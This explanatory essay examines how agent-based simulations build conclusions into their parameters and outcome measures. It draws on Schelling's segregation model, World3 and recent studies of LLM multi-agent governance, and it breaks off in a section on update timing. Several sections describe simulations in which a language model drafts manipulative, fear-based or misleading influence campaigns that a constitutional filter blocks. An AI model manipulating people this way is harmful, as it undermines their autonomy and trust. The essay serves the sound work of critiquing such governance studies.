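# How agent-based simulations can build their conclusions into their own parameters

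## What does it mean for a simulation to contain its own conclusion?

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individual agents follow rules and interact to produce a collective outcome. The agents may represent households, traders, voters or fishing boats. Researchers use these models when they have some idea of how individuals behave and want to know what happens when many of them behave that way at once. Epstein, in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, called the approach "generative" to distinguish it from both inductive and deductive science. The researcher tries to explain a pattern by growing it from the behavior of individuals. More recently, some researchers have replaced the coded rules with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which determine what each agent says or does.

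The designer of an agent-based simulation settles a good deal before it runs. The old complaint that modellers get out only what they put in is true of every simulation, so it is useless as a criticism of any particular one. A related complaint is better, but it has to be stated carefully.

### Schelling's model of segregation

The economist Thomas Schelling devised the classic example around 1970, in a form simple enough to play by hand with coins on squared paper. Versions differ in detail. In a common one, households of two groups, A and B, occupy most cells of a square board at random, and the remaining cells stay empty. A household's neighbours are the occupants of the eight cells around it. Let s be the share of those neighbours who belong to its own group, and let τ be a threshold, the same for everyone. The moving rule has two parts:

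- if s ≥ τ, the household stays where it is;
- if s < τ, it moves to an empty cell where its share would be at least τ.

The program applies the rule to one household after another until none has cause to move. The researcher summarises the result by averaging s over all households. When the two groups are equal in size, the average starts near 50 per cent on a random board. With τ at 30 per cent, it usually climbs to around 70 per cent and the board separates into solid patches of A and B, although no household required more than 30 per cent of its neighbours to be of its own kind.

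Suppose an A household has two A neighbours and six B neighbours. Only 25 per cent of its neighbours are like it, which is below the threshold, so it leaves. Each of the six B households now has one fewer unlike neighbour, so its share of like neighbours rises. Each of the two A households has lost a like neighbour. If one of them had three A neighbours out of eight (37.5 per cent), it now has two out of seven (28.6 per cent), which is also below the threshold, so it leaves too. So one departure can set off another, and the movers settle where their own group is already fairly numerous.

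In this example, τ and the proportion of empty cells are parameters, values the designer sets before a run, which is one execution of the simulation. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random draws, here the starting positions and the order of moves. The average of s is the outcome measure, the formula or scoring rule that turns a run into the reported number.

### When a language model makes the choices

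In a traditional agent-based model, the programmer writes the agents' behaviour into the code. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, give the example of an economic agent that buys a certain amount of a resource at a given price and level of need. In a language-model simulation, the designer instead writes prompts that describe a person and a situation, and the program treats the language model's reply as that person's action. A language-model version of Schelling's board would have no τ, and would instead describe a household and its neighbours, ask whether the household wants to move, and act on the answer.

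Language models are attractive for simulations because they are trained on an enormous amount of writing by and about people, and their weights may hold information about human behaviour that no programmer could write down as rules. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, a researcher who sees a familiar social pattern in such a simulation cannot readily tell whether it came from that information or from something irrelevant to the question. They borrow the philosopher Frances Egan's distinction between what a system computes and the "intentional gloss" that a theorist puts on it. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. The claim that this amounts to a retired teacher deciding whether to leave the street is a gloss, which needs its own justification.

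When a language model replaces the threshold rule for when agents move, the designer still makes the other decisions. The designer chooses which actions are open to the agents, what the code does with an unclear reply, and the coefficients for everything outside the conversation, such as how fast rents rise or how quickly a memory fades. The designer also writes the prompts, sets the network that determines which agents see or hear which others, and fixes who acts first and how many rounds the run lasts. Many simulations add a shock at a chosen moment, such as a factory closure. Finally, the designer picks an outcome measure, which in these simulations is often a second language model with instructions for scoring transcripts. Schelling's checkerboard model already required most of these decisions, though not the prompts.

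### Every run is a deduction

A program only works out what follows from its instructions and inputs. Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, describe simulation as an "inference tool" for formal models that are too unwieldy to solve on paper. Anything that runs on a computer could in principle be written out as a set of equations. A single run is therefore a modest formal proof that its specification of the individuals is sufficient to generate the collective behaviour it displays. This is also true of models with random draws, because the seed is one more input, and the same program with the same inputs on the same machine gives the same result.

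Every simulation contains its conclusion in the same sense that Euclid's axioms contain the Pythagorean theorem. Pointing this out is not by itself an objection to a simulation, because it would apply equally to geometry. People learn from proofs because they cannot immediately see everything their premises imply. The same is true of simulations, and Galán and colleagues observe that running a model would usually have little point if modellers fully understood its results beforehand.

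A built-in result is a reported finding that a simulation's design fixes in advance, so that no run could have contradicted it. Whether a run could have contradicted it has to be judged over a range of inputs, because a program with every input held constant can produce only one result. The natural range is the seeds, starting positions and parameter values that the theory under study and the relevant evidence leave open. The runs are informative if the finding holds across that range because of how the mechanism works, and the mechanism might have worked differently, but not if no other result was ever possible. If the finding fails over most of the range and the author shows only the part where it holds, the finding depends on that selection.

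### Core assumptions, accessory assumptions and artefacts

To identify which assumptions produced a result, one has to sort them. Galán and colleagues divide a model's assumptions into two groups. Core assumptions express the theory under study, while accessory assumptions are included only because the program will not run without them. In Schelling's model, the core assumption is that households prefer not to be a small minority among their neighbours. Accessory assumptions include that households live on squares, have eight neighbours rather than four, and move one at a time. The program needs some geometry and some order of events, but the theory does not specify which.

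A simulation can go wrong in two ways. One is an error, which in this usage means that the program differs from what its developer believes it to be. For instance, the developer means to loop through all the agents but loops through only some of them. Whether a program contains an error therefore depends on what the developer intended. A line of code that replaces 2 + 2 with 5 is not an error if the developer wanted exactly that. Checking that the program does what its developer intended is called verification.

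An artefact can occur in a program without a single error. Here the developer knows perfectly well what the model is and is mistaken about which part of it produced the result. An artefact is an outcome caused by an accessory assumption but credited to the theory. The example in Galán and colleagues is a model on a grid of square cells whose author believes that the shape of the cells makes no difference. Someone switches to hexagons and the striking result is gone. The theory is the same in both versions, so the theory was not what produced it. They add that an artefact stops being one as soon as somebody discovers it, much as a lost object is no longer lost once found. The square grid may stay in the model; the author now knows, and can say, that the result belongs to square grids. (Later researchers have put Schelling's own accessory settings through tests of this kind.)

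Galán and colleagues separate four roles in building a model, though one person often fills them all: a "thematician" states the theory in ordinary language, a modeller formalises it, a computer scientist turns the formal version into something a machine can execute, and a programmer writes the code. Artefacts enter through the work of the modeller and the computer scientist, because the theory as first stated has no accessory assumptions and a programmer with complete instructions adds none. For example, if the theory leaves "neighbours" undefined, the modeller picks one of many possible definitions and assumes that any other would have worked as well. Published papers usually describe the modeller's version, but the computer ran the computer scientist's approximation of it, so readers may be unable to see some of the choices.

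Language models make it harder to separate a simulation's theory from its accessory details. In Schelling's program, the threshold and the shape of the cells are on separate lines, so anybody can change one without changing the other. A prompt, however, is continuous prose. A sentence that describes a household as uneasy about being outnumbered states the theory, but its tone, length and position in the text are accessory details that are hard to separate from it.

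### Three ways for a result to be built in

With this vocabulary it is possible to separate three cases that the single phrase "built in" runs together.

A result may be true by definition of the measure. Suppose that a researcher, instead of averaging s, scored segregation as the percentage of households whose share of like neighbours is at least τ. Every run that comes to rest would then score 100 per cent, whatever the final map, because a run comes to rest only when all households meet the threshold. This follows from the definition of the score and the stopping rule, so nobody needs to run the simulation to find it out. Even a full chessboard of alternating As and Bs, about as mixed as a board can be, would score 100 per cent at τ = 30 per cent, because each household has four like neighbours out of eight in the interior, two out of five at the edges, and one out of three in the corners.

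In other cases the measure is innocent and the equations fix the direction of the result at every admissible parameter value. Consider a stock of minerals R that people draw on and nothing replenishes. With population P and consumption per head c, each time step gives

R(next) = R(now) − P × c × (length of the step).

Because the model leaves out any inflow, the stock falls for any positive P and c. A researcher could plot the results for a thousand values of c, and a reader who has noticed the minus sign would learn nothing from them about whether the stock falls. A simulation is still a sensible way to find how fast it falls, which may be very hard to foresee if P depends on food, food on industry, and industry on R.

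In the remaining case, the result holds only under an incidental setting, such as a square grid, or in a narrow range of values, such as a coefficient between 0.40 and 0.45. Neither the measure nor the equations guarantee the result, and runs of the same model with other settings would have produced a different one. The designer therefore determines the result by choosing the setting. This case is the hardest of the three to detect by reading, because the formulas don't show it, and it is the only one in which the result may surprise the author as much as anyone else.

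Schelling's result does not fit any of these descriptions well. The average of s can stay at 50 per cent, as it does on the chessboard, where everyone is content at a threshold of 30 per cent. A fully mixed town that satisfies all its inhabitants is therefore possible under the rules. Segregation also does not occur at every threshold. At τ = 0 nobody ever moves, and at very demanding thresholds households can keep searching for an acceptable cell without the board ever becoming segregated. But over a broad middle range, runs that start from random positions lead away from the mixed arrangements that would have suited everybody. This follows from the assumptions, though few people would have guessed it from reading them. It is also a counterexample to the inference, which people were making, that a sharply divided city must have strongly prejudiced residents.

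### "Malthus in, Malthus out"

The complaint first drew wide public attention when critics made it about a model with no individual agents. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, reported on World3, a simulation of the world from 1900 to 2100. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it for the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and officials. World3 tracks totals, such as population, capital, farmland and pollution, and the flows between them. In the standard run, the world uses up its non-renewable resources by the middle of the twenty-first century, and industry, food and population decline steeply. Doubling the initial resources still leads to collapse, but pollution causes it.

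*Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012) shows how much the designers had to decide. The program has about 150 equations, of which only 33 describe stocks and flows that must balance like a set of accounts. The rest carry influences from one part of the model to another and can take almost any mathematical form, and they draw on more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. For example, life expectancy depends on health services, nutrition, pollution and crowding, and the designers had to choose whether to add or multiply these four influences. If health services fell to zero, adding would remove only their contribution, whereas multiplying would reduce life expectancy to zero. The team multiplied them and limited the result to between 20 and 80 years.

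A group at the University of Sussex examined the model sector by sector. Their critique, *Thinking about the future* (Cole, Freeman and colleagues), opens with a chapter by Christopher Freeman called "Malthus with a computer", after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued around 1800 that population tends to outrun food. In September 1973 two of the group presented the same theme at a conference of corporate planners in Brussels. The printed version, *Malthus in, Malthus out?* (Julien and Freeman, 1974), makes the charge most plainly, arguing that modellers who choose clearly pessimistic data and parameters can only get pessimistic results, and that rigid relations between the parameters make matters worse.

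For evidence, Julien and Freeman concentrated on the capital sector. Sensitivity studies, which vary a model's inputs to see how much each one changes the output, had identified it as one of the two most influential sectors. World3 holds the ratio of industrial capital to yearly output at 3 for the whole period, though the economist Simon Kuznets had found values from 2 to 8 even within the most industrialised countries. It assumes constant returns in industry and diminishing returns in farming and mining. It gives industrial capital an average life of 14 years. Dennis Meadows had calculated that a life of 21 years would have brought the catastrophe forward to 1970, and took this as a sign that 14 was about right. Julien and Freeman were reasonably unconvinced. Given the rest of the model, the absence of a catastrophe in 1970 is evidence against 21, but it hardly singles out 14. Meadows's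 calculation also shows how much the model's result depended on this number.

The Sussex group then changed several sectors at once. They assumed that new technology would open up ocean resources, goods would last longer and more of them would be recycled, pollution controls would spread, and food policy would improve. With those values, population in the same model grows until at least 2150.

The MIT team replied in print the same year. MacNeil (2025) quotes the reply at length in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, a history mostly sympathetic to the team. The team accused its critics of attacking "the straw man of perfection" when society had to act on the best models it could get. They denied having forgotten technology, but objected to treating it as a "cost free, purely beneficial, miraculous force". They also suggested that the Sussex runs had their own conclusion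 built in, remarking somewhat sarcastically that exponential growth naturally becomes possible once somebody puts "exponential technologies" into the model.

The rerun undermines the claim in *The Limits to Growth* that further revisions would not substantially alter its broad conclusions, but it is also a problem for the slogan. If new values in the same equations can postpone the collapse past 2150, then the equations did not fix the collapse before 2100, and the dispute is about which values are admissible. In particular, the two sides disagreed about whether technical progress arrives more or less by itself when resources run short, or comes late, at a cost, and only if societies choose to pay for it. No run of World3 could settle that, because each side had to assume an answer before starting. The model's structure did guarantee that growth could not continue for ever, because World3's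 resource stock has no inflow and can only shrink. But showing that would not have required 150 equations, and the dispute was over the date.

### What the model is for

The MIT team also defended their graphs by writing that they were not exact predictions and indicated only the system's "behavioural tendencies". As American Scientist points out, the same book contains blunt statements about what will happen within a hundred years, and Jay Forrester, the engineer who devised the method and the first version of the model, recommended to a congressional committee that governments curtail investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. It is hard to justify advice of that kind with a tendency. The evidence a simulation needs depends on what its author uses it for, and here showing tendencies, making predictions and advising governments were not kept separate.

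A simulation used as an illustration has the fewest requirements to meet. It makes an idea clear by giving one concrete instance, and it may serve as a counterexample, as Schelling's board does. It has to be free of errors, and its author has to say which features matter. It can't show how often such a process occurs, or whether it occurred in Chicago. Even when the equations fix the direction of a result, the result can illustrate those equations well, as long as nobody presents it as a discovery.

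An explanation is a claim that a certain mechanism produced something people have observed. To support that claim, a simulation must reproduce the observation in some well-defined respect, but that is not enough. Zhao and colleagues quote the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which multiply numbers quite well but do not explain how most people multiply. The author must also give reasons to think that the model's parts correspond to parts of the real process, and show that the result does not depend on an incidental feature of the model. A result that does depend on one is an artefact, and the explanation fails because it has misidentified the cause.

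A model used for prediction must correctly anticipate data that its author did not have, preferably more than once. Success on data that was already available proves little, because the author could have adjusted the model until it fitted. However, a predictive model need not resemble the process it predicts. A barometer, for example, is useful for forecasting rain even though its needle does not cause rain.

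Holding a barometer's needle still doesn't prevent rain, and a model that only reproduces a pattern is no better a guide to what would happen if someone intervened. Yet many people want simulations to inform interventions, such as a city changing its housing rules or a platform changing its feed. That requires the kind of evidence that supports an explanation, which Zhao and colleagues find missing from much of the early work with language models. In that work, researchers often check whether human judges find the agents' dialogue believable, which is evidence about single agents, and then make claims about the collective outcome. Some then use the simulation to test interventions, as though they had already shown that its mechanism is plausible.

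## How do vetoes and damping coefficients decide a comparison in advance?

To test an intervention in a simulation, researchers usually run the same artificial society under two or more regimes, called arms. One arm has the safeguard, another lacks it, and the difference between their scores counts as the effect. The comparison is informative when the safeguard changes the score through the agents' actions. In many simulations of governance, however, the safeguard changes the score directly, through a scripted veto or a damping coefficient. A scripted veto is a coded rule that blocks certain actions whatever the agents decide. A damping coefficient is a number that shrinks a quantity, such as harm or exposure to propaganda, at each step or dose. If the designer gives one arm a stronger veto or heavier damping and then scores both arms on the quantity that these reduce, arithmetic determines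 which arm wins.

### A model small enough to solve by hand

Suppose that a shock of size s hits a society. A veto of strength v, between 0 and 1, blocks that share of it, and the rest decays at a rate d per step. The harm that remains k steps later is

H = s(1 − v)(1 − d)^k.

Let the ungoverned arm have v = 0 and d = 0.05, and the governed arm v = 0.30 and d = 0.10. With s = 100, harm starts at 100 in the ungoverned arm and 70 in the governed one, and after ten steps it stands at 59.9 and 24.4. A researcher could repeat this for thousands of shocks and plot pairs of curves that never cross. Dividing one arm's harm by the other's is quicker. Writing v′ and d′ for the governed arm, the ratio of governed to ungoverned harm is

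(1 − v′)/(1 − v) × [(1 − d′)/(1 − d)]^k.

The size of the shock cancels out of the ratio. If v′ is larger than v, and d′ is at least as large as d, the ratio is below 1 at every k. If v′ equals v and only d′ is larger, the arms tie at the moment of the shock and the governed arm leads from the next step onwards. The choice of k changes the size of the lead but not its sign. As with the mineral stock that has no inflow, the direction of the result is known before the model is run.

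Adding randomness does not change this. If s varies at random and both arms receive the same shocks, the governed arm does better in every run. If each arm draws its own shocks, a lucky ungoverned run may beat an unlucky governed one, but over many runs the averages follow the order the coefficients imply.

When a shock arrives at every step, what remains of earlier shocks accumulates, and the harm just after each new shock settles at s(1 − v)/d, because 1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … equals 1/d. In the example, this is 2,000 without governance and 700 with it. The effects of the two coefficients multiply, so two modest-looking settings can cut long-run harm to about a third.

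If the veto can also block useful actions, it may help or harm. Suppose it blocks a share w of useful actions that are worth b in total. At the moment of the shock, the veto then improves the balance only if v × s is greater than w × b. If the designer sets v and w, simple algebra still gives the answer without a simulation. Running one can reveal something new when the agents' behaviour determines v and w, for instance because agents look for ways round the veto or stop proposing useful actions for fear of it.

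*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers and affected communities should hold a binding veto over military uses of AI research. Its appendix contains a toy model very similar to the one just described. Harm is H = H₀(1 − I), where H₀ is the harm without any intervention, set at 100. The intervention I is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, which represent how much ethical review takes place, how enforceable it is, and how much restraint the actors show.

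The model sets enforceability to 1 with a veto and to α^(n−1)/n without one, where n is the number of actors in the chain and α is the chance that each coordinates with the rest. The defaults, α = 0.95 and n = 6, give 0.129. Restraint without a veto comes from a small game in which actors weigh funding against prestige, and the default coefficients give 0.15. With a veto, restraint is whatever level the designer enters. Under full ethical review, harm is therefore 100 × (1 − 0.129 × 0.15), or about 98, without a veto, and 20 with a veto that enforces restraint of 0.8. The veto would lose only if the designer entered an enforced restraint below 0.02.

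Sahoo and colleagues call this a toy model and head their table of defaults "magic numbers". It illustrates the idea that responsibility shared among many parties is hard to enforce, and it would be unfair to treat it as a failed experiment. Their case for vetoes has to rest on the paper's discussion of nuclear inspections, ethics boards for medical research and export controls.

### Eighty agents and a filter

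The same structure is harder to see in a larger program. In March 2026 J. de Curtò and I. de Zarzà described Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance (CMAG), a system for preventing a language model from manipulating a population into cooperating. Their simulation has 80 agents on a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have many links and most agents have few. The language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, drafts influence campaigns, each with a theme, an intensity and a type of claim. Each agent has a fixed susceptibility to influence, and the average is 0.55.

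A run contains ten campaigns. For each, code expands the language model's draft into six candidates and plants violations among them as a stress test. A selector picks one candidate, and the agents that candidate targets receive a dose of influence that raises their exposure. Exposure spreads to neighbours and fades by 6 per cent a step. The filter rejected 23 of the 60 candidates, or 38 per cent, whereas the abstract gives the proportion of violating candidates as 70 per cent. The lower figure would fit a 70 per cent chance of a violation in each of three of the six candidates per campaign.

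The unconstrained arm selects the candidate expected to produce the most cooperation. The naive arm rejects any candidate with an intensity above 0.80, a fear theme, or exaggerated or misleading claims, then selects the most intense of those that remain. The governed arm applies the same rejection rules but favors milder candidates among the rest. It also multiplies every dose by 0.70 and adds 0.03 to the rate at which exposure fades.

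The filter catches the planted violations, which was almost guaranteed because they carry the labels it reads. The manipulation that governance prevents came from the stress-test code. The language model's own drafts consistently had a moral theme and factual claims, but in the unconstrained arm the selector chose a planted fear campaign over them all ten times, because the program assigns such campaigns the largest expected gain in cooperation.

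The headline outcome measure is the Ethical Cooperation Score, which multiplies cooperation, autonomy, integrity and fairness. Autonomy has this definition:

autonomy = 1 − 0.18 × (mean of exposure × susceptibility).

Anyone with the mean exposures can therefore calculate autonomy by hand, using 0.55 for susceptibility. For the governed arm, this gives 1 − 0.18 × 0.135 × 0.55 = 0.987.

| | Governed | Naive | Unconstrained |
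|---|---|---|---|
| Mean exposure | 0.135 | about 0.37 | about 1.23 |
| Autonomy, by hand | 0.987 | 0.963 | 0.878 |
| Autonomy, as reported | 0.985 | 0.960 | 0.867 |
| Ethical Cooperation Score | 0.741 | 0.733 | 0.645 |

The figures calculated by hand are slightly high because they use the product of the means rather than the mean of the product. If the more exposed agents are somewhat more susceptible than average, autonomy drops a little further. Replacing 0.55 with 0.60 reproduces the reported figures in all three arms to three decimal places.

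Much of the difference in exposure also follows from the settings. By the formula for repeated shocks, multiplying the dose by 0.70 and raising the decay rate from 0.06 to 0.09 should leave the governed arm with 0.70 × 0.06/0.09, or 47 per cent, of the exposure it would otherwise have had. The naive arm has the same filter, but the governed arm's campaigns were a little milder (a mean intensity of 0.57 against 0.64), which lowers the estimate to about 42 per cent of the naive arm's exposure. The reported figure is about 36 per cent, which is quite close given that the estimate ignores the network.

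So the program lowers exposure in the governed arm, and the outcome measure is 1 minus a constant times exposure, weighted by susceptibility. The governed arm could end up with less autonomy than the unconstrained one only if its campaigns were more than twice as heavy before damping, and its filter rejects heavy campaigns. The finding that governance preserves autonomy therefore restates the design. It combines two cases from the previous section, since the equations fix the direction of the difference and the outcome measure is defined so that the score reflects it.

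### What the coefficient 0.18 does to the score

The governed arm's score is about 15 per cent higher than the unconstrained arm's (0.741 against 0.645). Its cooperation is lower, at 0.770 against 0.873, so the lead comes from the other three components. Autonomy's share of the lead depends on the coefficient 0.18, and readers can calculate the effect of other values from the reported components.

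With a coefficient of 0.18, the unconstrained arm loses 0.133 of autonomy and the governed arm loses 0.015, and both losses grow in proportion to the coefficient. If cooperation, integrity and fairness stay at their reported values, the governed arm leads by about 1 per cent when the coefficient is 0 and by 34 per cent when it is doubled to 0.36. The agents and campaigns are the same in both cases. Exposure has no unit outside the program, so it is hard to see what observation could support setting the coefficient at 0.18 rather than at half or twice that.

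The integrity and fairness scores also look like rescaled exposure. The average gap in exposure between hubs and the rest of the network is 0.082 in the governed arm and 0.493 in the unconstrained arm. Fairness falls short of 1 by 0.018 in the governed arm and 0.112 in the unconstrained arm. Both shortfalls are 22 or 23 per cent of the gap, which is what a fixed penalty on unequal exposure would produce. Integrity is 0.995 in the governed arm, and the composite score implies about 0.96 in the unconstrained arm. Their shortfalls from 1 are nearly proportional to mean exposure. The unconstrained arm ran misleading campaigns throughout, so an integrity score of 0.96 can't be measuring how truthful it was.

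Three of the four components thus vary with the quantity that governance suppresses. Without them, the composite would reduce to cooperation, and the unconstrained arm would lead by 13 per cent. Which arm wins depends on how heavily the designer penalises exposure, a value judgement that cannot be derived from the runs.

The headline figures come from one run per arm. De Curtò and de Zarzà then repeated the comparison with five seeds, fifteen runs in all, and the arms ranked in the same order every time on autonomy, integrity, fairness and the composite score. The composite averaged 0.737 for the governed arm and 0.650 for the unconstrained one, so the governed arm's lead shrank slightly, to 13 per cent. The unconstrained arm's single-run autonomy of 0.867 lies below its five-seed interval of 0.877 to 0.905, although they write that all the single-run values lie within these intervals.

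The paper's significance tests are an odd small example of a built-in result. When a rank test compares five runs with five, the lowest p-value it can return is 0.0079, which it returned here when the two groups separated perfectly. Correcting for fifteen comparisons raises that to 0.12, so no outcome could have passed the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper more or less acknowledges this and relies on effect sizes instead. For autonomy, the arms differ by 10.7 standard deviations, where researchers usually call 0.8 large, but that mostly reflects how little the seeds disturb a nearly arithmetic relation. Varying four parameters that all the arms share left the ranking unchanged, but for autonomy the formula more or less guarantees that.

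De Curtò and de Zarzà state the mechanism openly in their conclusion, where they credit the 0.70 multiplier and the extra decay with limiting influence "even when policy selection is identical across governance modes". They also published the code. Their study shows that a filter can sit between a language model and a population, reject what its rules list, and record the reasons. Governance lowered cooperation by about 0.10, both in the single run and over five seeds. A decrease was expected, because the unconstrained selector looks only for cooperation. Its size could not have been predicted from the settings alone, because it depends on how influence spreads, fades and turns into decisions.

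The study can't support the claim that governance preserves autonomy, or the abstract's statement that constitutional constraints are "necessary" for ethically stable outcomes. Either claim would need a measure of autonomy that could have counted against governance, such as a test of whether agents still change their minds when they meet a good reason to.

### Language-model agents and a different measure

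Two months later the same researchers, with a third author, took a step in that direction. De Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate (2026), in *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, put language models in the place of the responding agents. Thirty agents have personalities such as sceptic, conformist or opportunist. A formula gives each a basic probability of cooperating, and the language model then reads the campaign message in character and reports how far it shifts that probability, between −0.30 and +0.30. A clearly negative shift counts as backlash. Autonomy has a new definition:

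autonomy = 1 − 0.35 × (persuasion rate) − 0.15 × (backlash rate).

The agents' reactions now determine the score, and the ranking reverses. Over five seeds, autonomy averages 0.725 in the governed arm and 0.842 in the unconstrained one. De Curtò and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. Working backwards from their averages, we can estimate that about 65 per cent of messages persuaded their readers in the governed arm, against about 19 per cent in the unconstrained arm, where readers tended to resent the messages. Under this formula, being persuaded by an honest message lowers autonomy more than twice as much as resenting a manipulative one.

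That may not be what anyone means by autonomy. The paradox also depends on the weights. If one swaps them, so that the penalty is 0.35 for backlash and 0.15 for persuasion, the governed arm leads again on the same averages, by 0.79 to 0.76. The ranking therefore depends on both the measure and the weights.

Integrity also has a new definition, which ties it even more closely to the filter. A campaign scores 1 if it is labeled factual, 0.2 if exaggerated and 0 if misleading. The governed arm rejects every campaign not labeled factual, so its integrity is always 1. The unconstrained arm averages 0.07. Because the composite score multiplies its components, a misleading campaign has a composite score of zero.

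The designers again supply the misleading campaigns themselves. The prompt for the language model that drafts campaigns allows only "FACTUAL" in the claims field, and code adds the misleading candidate with a probability of 65 per cent. In a separate test on 2,000 synthetic sets of candidates, the unconstrained selector chose a misleading one 63.3 per cent of the time, so it chose the added candidate almost whenever there was one.

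This also explains a result that looks like strong replication. De Curtò and colleagues tried five different language models, alone and in mixed pairs, and integrity was 1 in every governed run and 0 in every unconstrained run. But the formula for integrity does not use the agents' replies, so the score would be the same if the agents replied at random, as long as the selector still picked the planted candidate.

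The paper recomputes the composite score in several ways from the same runs to check whether the composite itself was producing the result. The governed arm leads by 0.153 when the components are multiplied and by 0.210 when they are averaged. When integrity is left out, it trails by 0.012, which is practically level. The paper argues that dropping integrity means declaring factual honesty irrelevant to ethics, which is "a normative choice, not a robustness failure". That is a reasonable ethical position, and many people would agree that cooperation obtained by lying should score nothing. But in that case the verdict follows from the ban on lying, and simulating thirty agents over fifty time steps contributes nothing to it. The paper itself describes its headline result as "a near-deterministic scoring geometry".

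Cooperation is the informative measure in these runs. When agents follow a simple formula, as in the CMAG study, manipulation raises cooperation, which reaches 0.922 in the unconstrained arm and 0.728 in the governed arm. When language models judge the messages, the five-seed averages are 0.257 and 0.275, a difference well within the noise. The loss of cooperation under governance that the CMAG study measured disappears if the agents can take offence. Neither the filter nor the scoring formula determined this result in advance, so it could have come out differently. The runs don't show whether people would take offence to the same degree.

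### Built-in failure, and some open comparisons

A simulation's design can also guarantee that governance looks useless. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) simulates a market in which each interaction has a probability p of being beneficial. Toxicity is the average of 1 − p over the interactions that go ahead. One policy parameter, ρ, makes agents pay for a share of the harm they are expected to cause, from none (ρ = 0) to all (ρ = 1).

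Toxicity was 0.3150 at all six values of ρ tested, while total welfare fell almost linearly from 262 to −68 as ρ rose. The program uses ρ only as a deduction from the agents' payoffs. A charge on harm is supposed to work by giving people a reason to behave differently, but these agents follow scripts that ignore ρ, so raising it lowers their payoffs without changing what they do.

Aiersilan and Savitt explain this in their discussion, although the abstract presents the collapse in welfare as a finding. In a companion experiment, they combined the charge with an adaptive standard for accepting interactions. At ρ = 1, toxicity then fell by 34 per cent and welfare rose by 137 per cent. The original result therefore applies to scripted agents with a fixed standard, and a regulator can learn very little from it about charges of this kind.

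Another mechanism in the same program, a "circuit breaker", suspends any agent whose recent toxicity passes a threshold. Suspensions change who trades with whom, so they can affect toxicity. Average toxicity was 0.335 with the strictest threshold, 0.300 with the next and 0.333 with the one after that. A reader would not have guessed from the equations that the middle of these three thresholds would give the lowest toxicity.

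A single simulation may contain both built-in and open results, and a paper can distinguish between them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) does this for a simulated town of language-model agents. Where a coded rule refused every criminal act, the paper describes the rule as stopping harm "by construction". The town's survival and the deterrent effect of punishment were open results that could only be found by running the simulation.

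The direction of a result is less likely to be fixed in advance when the agents have to write the rules themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five language-model agents share a fishery that collapses if they take too much. They can propose and vote on rules, which the program enforces, including fines for excessive catches, transfers between agents and the exile of a member. The designers still decide what kinds of rule are possible, but the agents may choose bad ones, or none. Self-government raised the survival of the whole group by 22.5 percentage points when there were enough fish for everyone, but the advantage disappeared when the fishery could not support all five.

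## How does the timing of shocks, turns and deadlines change the result?

In the small model of harm after a shock, H = s(1 − v)(1 − d)^k, the designer chooses k, the number of steps between the shock and the measurement, as freely as the coefficients. Suppose that two arms have the same veto, and that harm decays by 5 per cent a step in the ungoverned arm and by 20 per cent in the governed one. The ratio of governed to ungoverned harm is then (0.80/0.95)^k, which falls towards zero as k grows. For a shock of 100 and no veto in either arm, the model gives these figures:

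| Steps after the shock (k) | Ungoverned harm | Governed harm | Reduction | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 16% | 15.0 |
| 5 | 77.4 | 32.8 | 58% | 44.6 |
| 9 | 63.0 | 13.4 | 79% | 49.6 |
| 20 | 35.8 | 1.2 | 97% | 34.7 |

A researcher who measures harm one step after the shock will report that governance reduces it by 16 per cent, and one who measures it after twenty steps will report 97 per cent. In a run of fixed length, the date of the shock determines k, the number of steps between the shock and the final measurement. If the run ends at step 10, a shock at step 9 produces the 16 per cent reduction and a shock at step 5 produces a 58 per cent reduction. The percentage reduction keeps rising with k, but the difference in points between the two arms peaks nine steps after the shock and then narrows, because little harm remains in either arm.

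If the arms differed only in their vetoes, the decay terms would cancel and the percentage would be the same at every k. But if one arm has the stronger veto and the other the faster decay, which arm has less harm depends on the timing. An arm with a veto of 0.30 and a decay of 5 per cent has less harm than an arm with no veto and a decay of 10 per cent for the first six steps, and more from the seventh onwards.

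### Everyone at once, or one at a time

Timing also matters within a step. Agents can update synchronously, all acting at once on the same state of the model, or asynchronously, acting one at a time and responding to the changes earlier agents have made. Theories of social behaviour rarely specify which to use, so the schedule is usually an accessory assumption.

The best-known dispute about timing concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In 1992 the biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May placed the game on a square grid. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes their model as having one free parameter, b, and players who either always cooperate or always defect. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b (more than 1) from a cooperator, and every other payoff is 0. In each round, every player plays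 its eight neighbours and itself and adds up its scores. All players then simultaneously switch to the strategy of the highest scorer in their own neighbourhood.

Defection would take over if everybody played everybody, but on the grid cooperators and defectors both persisted indefinitely, in striking patterns. The result became standard evidence that territory favours cooperation.

A year later, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, Huberman and Glance objected that natural societies seldom have a global clock. They filled a 99 × 99 grid with cooperators and put a single defector in the centre. With synchronous updating, they reproduced one of Nowak and May's symmetrical patterns after 217 generations. When they let at most one player update at a time, keeping the average number of updates per generation the same, every player was defecting within about a hundred generations.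 This happened whenever the starting grid contained at least one defector.

The scores along a long, straight border between defectors and cooperators suggest why. Let b be 1.9. Each defector on the border touches three cooperators and scores 5.7. Each cooperator on the border touches five other cooperators, also plays itself, and scores 6. Because the cooperators score higher, the whole front row of defectors converts at once under synchronous updating, and the border stays straight.

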